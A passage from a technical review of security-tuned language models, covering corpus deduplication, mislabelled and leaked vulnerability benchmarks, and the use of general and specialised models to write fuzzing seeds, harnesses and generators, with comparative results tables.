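A program usually assigns the labels by finding the commit that fixed a published vulnerability and marking every function the commit changed as vulnerable. But a commit that repairs a faulty parser may also change its callers, its tests and unrelated functions, which are then marked vulnerable too. Future advisories may also contain less detail. NIST, the US agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), announced in April 2026 that it would add details to the riskiest records first, after submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

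Writing about security is repetitive because databases, vendors and news sites republish the same advisories. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extracted 15.3 billion tokens of mostly security-related text from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. Removing near-duplicates left 2.57 billion, so 83% of the text was surplus copies. FineWeb is deduplicated only within each snapshot of the web, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times.

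### Four corpora and their models

Four recent projects continued training a general 8-billion-parameter model on security text. Primus, from Trend Micro, combines the web text above with 190 million tokens from trusted sites and the company's own threat experts. A classifier selected the web pages using a lenient threshold. Only about half the pages with the lowest accepted scores were about security, so the corpus unintentionally includes some general text.

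To train Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, Kassianik and colleagues crawled 4 terabytes of raw data and kept 25 gigabytes. They avoided FineWeb because its English-language filter rejects many CVE descriptions, which are full of abbreviations and code. Primus and RedSage use FineWeb and add vulnerability records separately.

In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) selected 89.8 billion security tokens from FineWeb, about 0.5% of the total. They added general educational text equal to 30% of that amount and removed near-duplicates across the whole mixture, which left 46.8 billion tokens. They report a 48% reduction, but this figure appears to compare the deduplicated mixture with the security text alone. The full mixture would have held about 117 billion tokens, so deduplication removed about 60%. To save compute, they trained on only the most recent quarter of the deduplicated text,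 then on curated documents. The curated documents still contain some repetition because the team collected MITRE's security catalogues directly and also included a part of Primus that contains them.

*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken et al., 2026) started from only 64.7 million tokens of vetted text. A language model rewrote this text as textbook chapters, paraphrases, questions with answers, and analyses. The same model then scored the results, and the team discarded everything below 8 out of 10.

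| | Primus | Foundation-Sec-8B | RedSage | MiST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Main source | Web text, trusted sites, expert reports | Own web crawl | Web text, curated documents | Vetted text, rewritten by a model |
| Tokens | 2.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 11.7 billion web, 0.85 billion curated | 0.98 billion |
| Deduplication | Near-duplicates | Repeated paragraphs | Near-duplicates across the web mixture | None reported |
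| General text | None added deliberately | None reported | About 23% of the web mixture before deduplication | 4% |
| Average gain in points | 3.1 on six tests | 2.9 on four tests | 3.8 on nine tests | 4.8 on 13 tests |

The teams used different tests and starting models, so the last row cannot be used to rank the corpora. Some of the published gains also look larger than those in the table. Yu and colleagues report an improvement of 15.88%, calculated by adding six scores and subtracting the model's average error on a seventh test. The subtraction lowers the starting total from 3.57 to 2.29, so the same gain becomes a larger percentage. The finished MiST model scored 13.1 points above Qwen3-8B, but most of that came from fine-tuning. The 4.8 points in the table are the difference between two models that received the same fine-tuning, only one of which was trained on the security corpus.

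Primus, Foundation-Sec-8B and RedSage all had their largest gain in accuracy, between 9 and 15 points, on the same test. The model is given a CVE description and must name the type of flaw, using the categories of a public catalogue called CWE. The NVD publishes the answer next to the description, so a corpus that includes its records may contain the test. Ovadia and colleagues removed the CVE records used in this test from their seed corpus, and their security corpus still added 7.1 points. Leakage may therefore not explain the whole gain, but the other three teams don't describe removing these records from their pre-training text.

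### Quiz scores and real code

Eleven of the 13 MiST tests ask about facts, advisories or threat reports. The other two use code from PrimeVul, a 2024 collection with 435 test pairs. Each pair is a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text, according to *AEGIS* (2026). A model solves a pair only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the repaired one. The model answers immediately in one version of the test and reasons first in the other.

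| Model | Average of all 13 tests | Pairs solved, immediate answer | Pairs solved, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Primus | 50.6% | 0.3% | 13.4% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 53.5% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| RedSage | 56.5% | 1.6% | 14.8% |
| MiST | 61.7% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.2% | 8.4% | 10.1% |

RedSage and Qwen3-8B share a base model. RedSage scored 7.9 points higher on average but solved about as many pairs, so its better knowledge of security did not make it much better at finding flaws. MiST did improve on code. Before the last stage of training, it solved 14.0% of pairs when answering immediately, compared with 2.9% for the version trained without the security corpus.

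Solving a pair means labeling both the vulnerable function and the non-vulnerable one correctly, so flipping a coin for each function would solve 25% of pairs. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) explain that models can do worse because they tend to give both functions the same answer, and a model that calls every function vulnerable solves no pairs. Of the 68 models they tested, 64 gave matching answers more often than they would have if their answers for the two functions were independent.

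To separate skill from guessing, they subtract the pairs a model gets exactly the wrong way round from the pairs it solves. A model that flags functions at random gets a net score of zero, however many it flags. These are results for 1,000 pairs:

| Model | Solved | Wrong way round | Same answer for both | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 3.7% | 70.9% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 1.9% | 80.4% | 15.8 |
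| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 11.2% | 68.0% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 1.9% | 87.0% | 9.2 |

Seven open models tuned for security had net scores between −3 and 4. Ovadia and colleagues do not report how many pairs MiST got the wrong way round, so part of its improvement could come from varying its answers more.

Most studies instead report F1, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. When half the functions are vulnerable, a model that flags all of them gets an F1 of 0.67, the same score GPT-5.2 got on these pairs.

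The functions contain usable clues about whether they are vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of open models, and it ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 78% of pairs of similar length. A baseline that only counted code tokens did so in 64%. Ranking two versions is easier than judging one function alone, but the result suggests that the models' activations contain information about vulnerabilities that is missing from their answers.

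### Specialised and general models

On quizzes, the small specialised models come close to much larger general ones. Suryanto and colleagues compared RedSage with GPT-5, a 2025 model, on nine security tests. RedSage averaged 81.1% and GPT-5 averaged 86.3%. An earlier version of RedSage, without the final preference training, beat GPT-5 at identifying flaw types, 76.7% to 74.2%. On general tests, GPT-5 was far ahead, 91.1% to 74.3%. MiST matched GPT-5.4-mini, but GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and Ovadia and colleagues turned off its separate reasoning mode.

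The pair tests give the most direct comparison between the security-tuned models and large general models of 2026. Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 both did better than all seven security-tuned models. No published comparison seems to include the frontier models released since, so the current gap is unknown.

Asking a general model to judge one function in isolation also understates what it can do with tools. Zhang and Chen gave the coding agent Claude Code the source code and the fix for each labelled function, and let it build the program and try inputs. The agent confirmed 20,510 of the 35,849 labels by triggering the flaw. It knew roughly where to look, so this result measures how well it reproduces flaws rather than how well it finds them. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes an open recipe for training models on this kind of work, using real vulnerabilities and feedback from running code.

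A specialised model can still be worthwhile for an organisation that can't send its code or incident reports to an outside company, because a model with 8 billion parameters can run on local hardware.

### How duplicates created VulRepair's apparent skill

VulRepair, a 2022 model, takes a vulnerable function and writes a fix. Its developers reported that it repaired 44% of the functions in its test set. Yadav and Wilson (2025) report in *R+R* that they became suspicious when they saw repairs that required information found only in the corrected code.

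The dataset merges two collections, Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which contain many of the same vulnerabilities. After Yadav and Wilson removed duplicates within each of the training and test sets, 796 of the remaining 1,615 test examples still appeared in the training set. They removed this overlap from the training set in one experiment and from the test set in a second. They also removed examples with the same code but different CWE types. Each score is the average of six training runs. UniXcoder is another code model trained on the same data.

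| Examples removed | Training examples | Test examples | VulRepair | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,776 | 1,706 | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Duplicates, overlap taken from the training set | 4,387 | 1,615 | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| Duplicates, overlap taken from the test set | 5,183 | 819 | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Also conflicting types, overlap taken from the training set | 3,995 | 1,595 | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Also conflicting types, overlap taken from the test set | 4,918 | 672 | 10.3% | 6.2% |

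If the original model repaired 13% of the functions it had not seen, it must have repaired about two thirds of the others to reach 40%. Duplicates also changed the ranking, since UniXcoder was slightly ahead with them and clearly behind without them. Yadav and Wilson attribute the gap between 9% and 13% to the size of the training set, but the test sets also differ. A repair counts only if it exactly matches the programmer's fix, so every score in the table may exclude correct repairs.

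Yadav and Wilson then checked by hand the labels of 68 deduplicated test examples from eight of the ten CWE types considered most dangerous. Only 30 had an accurate label, 38 contained enough code to judge the flaw and the fix, and 21 met both conditions. They lacked time to check the other two types, which together have twice as many examples, so the error rate for the whole dataset could be quite different. The dataset had a quality badge from the ACM, a professional body for computing. The badge is supposed to require an independent audit.

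*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports that 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models in security had some form of leakage of test data into training data. Its experiments added growing shares of the test data to the training sets of vulnerability detectors, and even partial leakage inflated the scores. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) describes the same problem in models that search code for exposed passwords and keys.

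### Wrong labels, PrimeVul and its successors

A study of common vulnerability datasets cited in *OpenAnt* (2026) found that 20 to 71% of labels were wrong and 17 to 99% of examples were duplicates. Another audit, cited by Zhang and Chen, examined 100 supposedly vulnerable functions from each of three datasets and found real vulnerabilities in only 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul.

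PrimeVul was designed to fix wrong labels, duplicates and leakage between training and test data, according to *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026). It contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions, with older code used for training and newer code for testing. But its labels still come from commits, and later teams have tried to check such labels by running the code.

When Zhang and Chen's agent found an input that triggered a flaw, it ran the same input on the fixed version of the program. It also checked whether the labelled function had caused the fault or had merely changed in the same commit. Across BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, it confirmed 57% of the labels and corrected 19%, so a quarter of the labels it could decide were wrong. It left 22% undecided, and about 2% could not be measured.

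Two of the researchers reviewed 581 of the decisions without knowing the agent's verdict and supported at least 90% of the sampled confirmations and corrections. Agreement with other people's manual labels was only fair to moderate.

About 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable were also labelled harmless, usually in another of the three datasets. Merging datasets without resolving these conflicts trains a model on contradictory labels for the same function.

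Zhang and Chen also tested five existing detectors. Correcting the test labels lowered F1 for all five on both BigVul and DiverseVul, by 0.04 to 0.27. Retraining on corrected labels then raised F1 for four of the five on each dataset.

*Beyond the Diff* (2026) introduces VulSpot, a dataset of 14,891 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C or C++ functions. It records how certain each label is and includes splits by project and by date.

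### More data or better data

Web text helped more than a smaller curated set in Primus, but less in RedSage. In Primus, 2.57 billion tokens of web text raised the combined score by 11.5%, while 0.19 billion tokens of trusted text raised it by 2.1%. In RedSage, curated text of at most 0.85 billion tokens added 3.6 points, while 11.7 billion tokens of web text added 1.9. Nearly all of that difference came from two tests based on CVE records, which are also in the curated sources. Both comparisons changed the size and the source of the data together, so neither shows which one mattered.

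Yu and colleagues also trained one model on 0.23 billion tokens of deduplicated web text and another on the same amount sampled before deduplication. The first did clearly better on security quizzes, though the paper shows this only in a chart. The second model's text contained fewer distinct pages, so the test demonstrates the value of variety rather than of better writing. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports a similar benefit in another narrow field, manufacturing, where a model trained on deduplicated text reached the same score in 35% fewer steps.

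Ovadia and colleagues compared their corpus with 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary security text, using the same base model and fine-tuning. The smaller synthetic corpus did better on nearly all tests. It also had different sources, a different format and some general instructions mixed in, so the reason is unclear. They learned more by training on one kind of rewritten text at a time:

| Rewritten security text | Tokens in the full corpus | Average score |
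|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.6% |
| Questions and answers | 66 million | 58.7% |
| Analyses of flaws and severity | 73 million | 58.8% |
| Textbook chapters and blog posts | 615 million | 59.2% |
| Paraphrases | 182 million | 60.3% |
| All four | 936 million | 62.4% |

Paraphrases worked slightly better than textbook chapters with less than a third as many tokens, so volume alone did not determine the result. But the team did not train on the original seed text repeated about 15 times, which would have matched the amount of rewritten text. The gain could come from new wording or from repeated exposure to the same facts.

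Both the quantity and the quality of training examples of flawed code measurably affect results. Yadav and Wilson first trained the repair models on about 530,000 ordinary bug fixes, then fine-tuned them on the same cleaned vulnerability data as before. VulRepair's score rose from 10.3% to 18.7% and UniXcoder's from 6.2% to 26.1%. They describe removing duplicates within the bug-fix collection but don't mention removing those it shared with the test set, so some of the gain may be due to leakage. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) cites experiments in which mislabeling 30% of examples lowered F1 by more than 20%.

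No study compares doubling a security corpus with correcting its labels at the same cost, and no experiment on prose about security has separated the effect of quality from that of size. Existing research therefore doesn't show whether size or quality limits today's models.

### Lost general ability

Continued pre-training lowered Foundation-Sec-8B's score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, from 61.7% to 59.3%. RedSage's MMLU score went from 78.7% to 78.6% after training on the web mixture, which included general text, then fell to 77.8% after training on the curated documents, which had no general text added. Its average over six general tests dropped from 70.9% to 69.2%.

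This pattern suggests that general text helps a model keep its abilities, but none of the four teams trained on the same corpus with and without general text. Other settings also differed, such as the peak learning rate, where MiST's was 20 times RedSage's.

Later fine-tuning can hide a loss. The finished RedSage and MiST models both scored higher on general tests than Qwen3-8B, which Qwen's developers fine-tuned from the same base model. But the fine-tuning data also differed, and most of MiST's was general. Primus dropped from 8.35 to 7.91 out of 10 on a conversation test. Yu and colleagues recovered most of this loss by merging its parameters with those of the original Llama model in a ratio of 75 to 25, which raised the score to 8.29 and hardly changed the security results.

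None of the four teams reports a separate programming test such as HumanEval, and Kassianik and colleagues say they did not design their model for coding. It is therefore unclear whether a code model keeps its programming skill after such training. There is some reason for concern because these corpora consist mostly of prose.

### Order of work for a builder

The builder should collect advisories from their original publishers and collect flawed code together with the commit that fixed it. Each item needs a record of its project, date, commit and CVE number, because later steps depend on them. General quality filters can reject this material, so they are worth testing on known examples first.

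The next step is to remove copies across all the sources together. Suppose a news site reprints a 150-word advisory and rewrites 20 consecutive words. The two texts have a similarity of 0.72, and Primus's deduplication settings would miss the pair about 36% of the time. Grouping advisories by CVE number catches such copies. For code, the builder should strip labels and markers before comparing. In one collection of bug fixes, Yadav and Wilson found another 1,319 duplicates in the training set after removing the tags that mark the faulty lines.

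Checking the labels on 100 random examples by hand gives their error rate to within about ten percentage points. If the old program still builds, running it gives stronger evidence, but failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove a function safe. Undecided examples are better kept separate than labelled harmless.

The share of general text in the four projects' corpora ranges from almost zero to about a quarter, with no evidence that any one share is best. A builder can train briefly with two or three shares and compare the results. The same trials can show how many epochs of the security text a model can train on before its results get worse. For a code model, the general portion should include ordinary code as well as prose.

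The builder has to choose the test set before a model rewrites any text, because a filter that looks for matching words can miss a paraphrase of a test record. A vulnerable function and its fix belong on the same side of the split, as in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), and so does every copy in other projects. As *From Lab to Reality* (2025) points out, splitting by project doesn't show whether a model can detect vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ends, so one test set should contain unseen projects and another only later vulnerabilities.

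The builder should run the same general and programming tests on the model immediately before and after continued pre-training. The second run should come before fine-tuning, which can hide a loss of ability. Pairs of flawed and repaired functions test security skill better than quizzes do, provided the builder also counts the pairs in which the model judges the flawed function safe and the repaired one flawed.

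## Using general code models for fuzzing

A model that helps with fuzzing writes something a computer can run, and a short test usually shows whether it compiles, reaches new code or causes a crash. The model doesn't have to judge whether code is vulnerable, which the models in the previous section did poorly. A general model can therefore be useful without further training, even if much of its output fails.

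### Four jobs for a model

| Job | What the model writes | Useful knowledge from pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Starting inputs, or search terms for finding them | File formats and their less common features |
| Mutation | Altered versions of existing inputs | Which parts can change without breaking the format |
| Harnesses | Programs that pass inputs to the code under test | Which library functions to call, and in what order |
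| Generators | Programs that then produce inputs without the model | The rules of the format, and ordinary programming |

*Towards Reliable LLM-Driven Fuzz Testing* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives ChatAFL as an example of mutation. ChatAFL prompts a model for the structure of network messages. In a request to play a video, the fuzzer then changes only fields such as the sequence number.

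Models can reproduce details of a library that they were not given. *LibLMFuzz* (2025) aimed to generate harnesses for closed-source libraries, so it withheld the header files, which declare a library's functions and types. The model added real headers and types anyway, presumably from its training data, and the harnesses failed to compile because the headers weren't available.

### Regular enough to pass, unusual enough to matter

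An image reader rejects a file with the wrong opening bytes before running most of its code. An ordinary image gets further, but mostly reaches code that ordinary images have already exercised many times. A good test input therefore follows most of the format's rules and is unusual in one or two respects.

Models trained to predict the next token mostly generate common code. If one training file in 10,000 uses a rare feature and a model reproduces it at the same rate, the feature has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 generated files. Duplicates of common files in the training data make the feature rarer still, as do sampling settings that favour the most probable tokens.

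The early systems dealt with this in different ways. TitanFuzz (2023) had one model write short programs that call the deep-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, and a second model fill in parts that the system had blanked out. FuzzGPT (2023) addressed the problem directly by collecting programs that had triggered bugs and using them as examples for the model, so that new programs would contain similarly unusual code. Fuzz4All (2024) extended the use of models to compilers and other software, with prompts based on documentation.

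According to Cheng and colleagues, only 27% of FuzzGPT's programs for PyTorch and 17% of those for TensorFlow were valid. Fuzz4All's validity rate was 56% lower than that of traditional fuzzers, yet its inputs covered 36.8% more code. A low validity rate can therefore be acceptable if the valid inputs are varied enough. Cheng and colleagues also cite CovRL-Fuzz, whose developers found, by contrast, that models tended to make changes that kept the grammar correct, which limited variety.

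One sign of repetition is how often a valid output adds nothing new. In *FuzzAgent*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted the valid harnesses that reached at least one new branch, an outcome of a condition in the code that earlier harnesses had missed. The share was 53% for PromptFuzz, an earlier tool that tries many combinations of functions, and 90% for FuzzAgent, which tells the model what remains unreached. Part of the gap arises because PromptFuzz kept up to 218 harnesses per library and FuzzAgent at most 31, and later harnesses have fewer new branches to find.

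Feedback also helps produce better seed inputs. *FuzzWise* (Dhulipala, Rong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to write inputs for Java programs and a second model to predict which lines each input would run. It discarded duplicates and inputs that seemed to add no coverage. Its seed sets had 42% fewer inputs than those of conventional methods and covered 10.7% more code.

These experiments show that a lack of variety is a problem and that feedback reduces it. None of them varied the amount of repetition in the model's training data, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from duplicated code.

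### Generators selected for variety

*ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) uses code coverage to select for variety. The system, ELFuzz, starts with a Python program that writes random text. CodeLlama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, creates 200 variants per round by filling in removed lines, continuing from a random point, or joining the start of one program to the end of another. ELFuzz runs 1,000 inputs from each variant, measures which code they reach, and keeps the ten variants that together reach the most. After 50 rounds, the remaining programs generate inputs without the model.

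ELFuzz selects generators by how many branches they cover together, rather than by their individual scores. Suppose generator A reaches 100 branches, B reaches 95 and C reaches 40, and that A also reaches 90 of B's branches but only 5 of C's. Keeping the two highest scorers would select A and B, which together cover 105 branches, whereas ELFuzz would select A and C, which cover 135. When Chen and colleagues kept the ten highest scorers instead, coverage fell by 6.6% to 62.5%, depending on the program under test.

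Chen and colleagues tested ELFuzz on seven programs, including the database SQLite, the standard Python interpreter and cvc5, which solves logical formulas. In ten minutes, its generators covered more code than four rival methods on every program, and more than five times as much as the second best on cvc5. They then used each method's inputs as seeds for AFL++, a widely used mutation-based fuzzer. After 24 hours, ELFuzz still had a large advantage on SQLite, cvc5 and an image library, but the rivals had nearly caught up on JSON and regular expressions, whose simple grammars suit random mutation.

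The generators produced some rare features, such as SQLite's `VACUUM` command, but missed others. Chen and colleagues examined 16 planted bugs that ELFuzz failed to trigger, and six required features its generators never used. One was Python's `match` statement, which was only added in 2021, so most older code doesn't use it. This fits the concern about common code, although six bugs are weak evidence.

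A stronger model can write a generator more directly. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the source code of seven Java targets and up to an hour to write and refine each generator. On six targets, at least one of three versions of the system covered more code than a human-written generator, and on four of these the difference was statistically significant. The largest gain, 148%, was over a human-written generator that only produced random bytes.

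On Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, the 31% gain came from uncommon constructs, such as labelled statements, that the agent found by reading Rhino's source. On other targets, the agent favoured simple programs that were more likely to be valid. For a compiler of typed Python, one generator had every function return a simple constant, which guaranteed the right type but ruled out more complex expressions. For a JavaScript compiler, one version of the system made its generator worse in three of five runs, in one case by simplifying the programs so that more of them would compile. An agent can therefore favour ordinary inputs because of its goal as well as its training data.

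### Finding unusual files instead of writing them

A model can also use its knowledge of a format to search for real files. In *SeedAIchemy*, Wen, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write search queries for GitHub, the web and bug trackers. For one set of searches, the model first lists 33 features of a format, such as embedded location data in an image, and then writes three queries for each. Listing the features first makes the model name rare ones that would otherwise turn up only by chance. A fifth module searches a public web archive without using a model. Standard software then removes files that add no coverage.

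Wen and colleagues ran AFL++ for 24 hours with four sets of seeds on Magma, a benchmark that puts old bugs back into current versions of nine programs and libraries. A bug counts as reached if the faulty lines run, and as triggered if the conditions for the failure are also met. G²FUZZ uses a model to write scripts that create the seeds.

| Seeds | Bugs reached | Bugs triggered | Coverage relative to Magma's seeds |
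|---|---|---|---|
| One file | 44.5 | 19.9 | 68% |
| G²FUZZ | 55.8 | 25.1 | 76% |
| SeedAIchemy | 75.9 | 33.9 | 91% |
| Magma's own, chosen by people | 76.7 | 35.3 | 100% |

SeedAIchemy came close to the human selection for about $0.06 in model fees per set of seeds. Real files seem more varied than files from model-written scripts, though SeedAIchemy also had far more material to choose from.

Lyu and colleagues found something similar with seeds that FuzzAgent collected from related projects. On 20 libraries, these seeds increased the number of branches reached by 19.9%, while seeds from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that continuously fuzzes more than a thousand open-source projects, increased it by 16.9%.

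### Harnesses from current models

The most direct comparison with human work is in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, by Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026). They chose 100 well-tested harnesses from OSS-Fuzz and had three systems write replacements, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their own system, QuartetFuzz, studies how programs should call the library before it writes a harness, then tests the harness with inputs designed to expose its mistakes. They counted a harness that failed to build or reached no code as having zero coverage.

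| Source of the harness | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Working harnesses | Cost per harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.7% | 17.6% | 100 | not reported |
| QuartetFuzz | 17.7% | 17.5% | 96 | $1.65 |
| PromeFuzz | 12.5% | 13.4% | 74 | $1.98 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 10.8% | 9.2% | 64 | $2.43 |

The tools around the model made a large difference. The best of five models produced 79 working harnesses with little more than a source-code viewer, a checklist and a loop for fixing build errors. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model than Sonnet, produced 76. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the gap may now be smaller.

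A better model can improve a system that already has good tools. FuzzAgent, which sets up and runs a complete fuzzing campaign, reached 45% more branches with DeepSeek V3.2 than OSS-Fuzz's existing harnesses did, at a cost of $3.17 per library. Replacing DeepSeek V3.2 with GLM-5.2 added another 18%.

Some targets remain hard for every tool. *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested SynapseFlow, which writes a harness in four stages and returns to an earlier stage after an error. SynapseFlow had the highest branch coverage on 24 of 25 C projects. But on libssh2, which implements an encrypted network protocol, it reached under 3% of the branches, and the other tools did worse. Random bytes rarely get past strict checks and encryption, however well the harness calls the library.

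Working harnesses can also produce false alarms. A harness that frees the same memory twice may crash inside the library even though the library has no bug. Published error rates are hard to compare. For PromeFuzz, Sheng and colleagues cite a precision of 89.7%, meaning that nearly nine in ten reported bugs were real. Zhang and colleagues measured 42.9%, and Lyu and colleagues 0.3%, or one real bug in 316 reports.

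Part of the difference comes from how a real bug is defined. Zhang and colleagues counted 21 of PromeFuzz's crashes as real bugs, but all 21 were in deprecated functions or in functions whose documentation makes the caller responsible for passing valid arguments. A team that excluded such cases would have counted none. Anyone choosing a tool should therefore run it on their own code and check a sample of the crashes.

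### Old bugs and known harnesses

OSS-Fuzz harnesses, test files and bug reports are public, so a model may have trained on the answer to a fuzzing test and might repeat it. That answer could be an existing harness, a file that once caused a crash, or a report that names the faulty function. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) points out that such leaks also make comparisons with traditional tools unfair, because those tools don't learn from data.

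*How Effective Are They?* (2023) acknowledges that some older OSS-Fuzz harnesses may have been in its models' training data. It argues against memorisation because many generated harnesses called functions that the OSS-Fuzz versions did not, and had a different coding style. This is good evidence against verbatim memorisation, but not against functional memorisation.

Sheng and colleagues replaced each human harness with an empty one before their agent started work, so the agent couldn't read the original. It could still recall the original from training, and a recalled copy would also match human coverage. In 17 of the 100 cases, however, the new harness was more than a copy: its line coverage was at least two percentage points higher, often because it called more functions or varied more options.

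Vikram's weakest result also suggests that models don't always reproduce a published solution. The human-written generator for BCEL, a library that reads Java class files, uses the library's own functions to build valid files. The agent instead wrote the files byte by byte in every version of the system, and its coverage was 54% lower.

Zhang and colleagues tried to limit contamination by adding 11 libraries that related studies had not used. But these include libxml2, expat and xz, which are among the best-known C libraries, so their code is very likely in the model's training data. Since all the tools ran on the same model, Qwen3-32B, contamination should distort their ranking less than their absolute scores.

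Evaluations that use reinserted bugs need particular care. Chen and colleagues planted bugs by undoing old security fixes, and CodeLlama may have trained on the tests that accompanied those fixes. They write that contamination is "exactly what we need", because the model has to know an input format to generate it. This is a fair argument about formats, but knowledge of a particular old bug would inflate the bug count without helping on new software. SeedAIchemy's search could also leak answers, because its bug-tracker module looks for files that caused past failures and could find ones that trigger the old bugs in Magma.

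New projects are a safer test if their code is really new. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) reports that some files in recently created repositories appeared to be adapted from files from as early as 2018. A tester can use bugs introduced after the model's training data ends, search older code for copies, and block the agent's access to the web. If a model triggers 30 of 40 old bugs but only 12 of 40 later ones, the second result is the better guide to future work, although the later bugs may also be harder because they survived more testing.

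Previously unreported faults are stronger evidence, since no bug report existed for the model to recall. FuzzAgent found 102 new bugs in its 20 libraries, and maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90. When QuartetFuzz corrected the order of calls in a human-written OpenSSL harness, fuzzing exposed a fault more than 25 years old. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) collected 77 known vulnerabilities from 43 projects and at first tested whether models could trigger them. The models often found other defects, so the benchmark now encourages them to find as many bugs as they can.

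### When a general model is enough

The cost depends mostly on how often the fuzzer calls the model. Wen and colleagues list a GPT-4o price of $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a 500-token input written entirely by the model costs half a cent, and a million such inputs cost $5,000. Having the model write inputs is affordable for a few hundred seeds but not for a whole campaign, in which a fuzzer may run hundreds of inputs per second.

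Creating a generator is a one-time cost, spread over all the inputs it produces. The cheapest version of Vikram's system cost $7.54 per generator. At 100 inputs per second, a three-hour run produces 1.08 million inputs, so each costs about 0.0007 cents plus ordinary computing costs. ELFuzz needed 41 hours on one GPU to create its SQLite generators. If the GPU costs $3 an hour, the total is about $122, or 0.004 cents for each of the 3.12 million inputs the team generated. A harness is also a one-time cost, because the fuzzer can reuse it without calling the model again.

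Paying engineers to check crashes may cost more than running the model. FuzzAgent's automatic checks passed 128 suspected bugs, of which 26 were false alarms. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each one, the false alarms alone take 13 hours.

A general model is usually enough for a public library or a well-documented text format, provided the developer can build the program and measure coverage. Chen and colleagues expect more trouble with proprietary software and binary formats, which are scarce in training data. The easiest fix to try first is adding documentation and sample files to the prompt. If the code is confidential, the developer can run a small open model on local hardware, as ELFuzz demonstrates.

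Saving money is rarely enough reason to train a specialised model. QuartetFuzz's harnesses cost $1.65 each, so a specialised model that cost $10,000 to train would have to write about 6,000 harnesses to recover that cost, even if it generated them for free.

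## Training a model for fuzzing

A specialised model makes the most sense where public examples are scarce, as with a new programming language, or where a fuzzer needs thousands of answers a day. *R1-Fuzz* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of using a large commercial model in a fuzzing campaign at about $40 per program per day. The paper's own model has 7 billion parameters and runs on local hardware.

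### The job and its examples

The right training examples depend on the model's task. A model that mutates inputs needs pairs of an input and a changed version that did something useful. A model that writes harnesses needs a library's function declarations together with a working harness. A model that writes whole test programs needs correct programs in the language and, ideally, some that exposed bugs.

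Pairs of inputs are the easiest to collect because fuzzers produce them automatically. AFL++, for example, names each saved input file to show which earlier input it came from. *LLAMAFUZZ* describes a model trained on such pairs, taken from AFL++ runs and experiment data from FuzzBench, a Google service for comparing fuzzers.

Many fuzzing inputs are binary files, which a language model can only read as text. LLAMAFUZZ converts each byte to two hexadecimal digits, which together form one token. The model's limit of 4,096 tokens excludes most PDF files. Anyone training a model for fuzzing should check which files such a limit excludes, because some faults occur only with large inputs.

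### Why fuzzing records repeat

A fuzzer makes each new input by slightly changing an old one, so its saved inputs form groups of near-copies. If one byte of a 1,000-byte image is changed, the result has a similarity of 0.99 to the original, measured on five-byte sequences. After 20 changes in separate places, the similarity is still 0.82.

Collecting more fuzzing records can add more duplicates. *FUZZCODER* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) fuzzed each of its programs several times to get more data. Campaigns that start from the same seeds tend to make the same easy discoveries first, so those discoveries recur in the data.

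He, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *FuzzAug* that consecutive inputs from a fuzzer are so alike that a model trained on them will write repetitive tests. They therefore shuffle each campaign's inputs before sampling. Without shuffling, the first hundred inputs would mostly be slight variations of one another.

### Removing copies by text, coverage or fault

A builder can define a copy in three ways, and each can remove something useful.

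| Basis of comparison | Treated as copies | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Inputs with similar bytes | A small change that runs different code |
| Coverage | Inputs that run the same code | Different values that make the same code behave differently |
| Distinct fault | Crashing inputs with the same underlying bug | Different ways of reaching that bug |

The variants of `total` from the first section illustrate the first two problems. The inputs 5 and 1,029 differ by one bit but run different lines of the Type III clone. If the number is part of a longer file, a text comparison will probably treat the two inputs as copies, while a coverage comparison keeps both. But in the formula version, 5 and 50,000 run the same lines, and only 50,000 causes an overflow. A coverage comparison would keep only one of them and might discard the input that exposes the bug.

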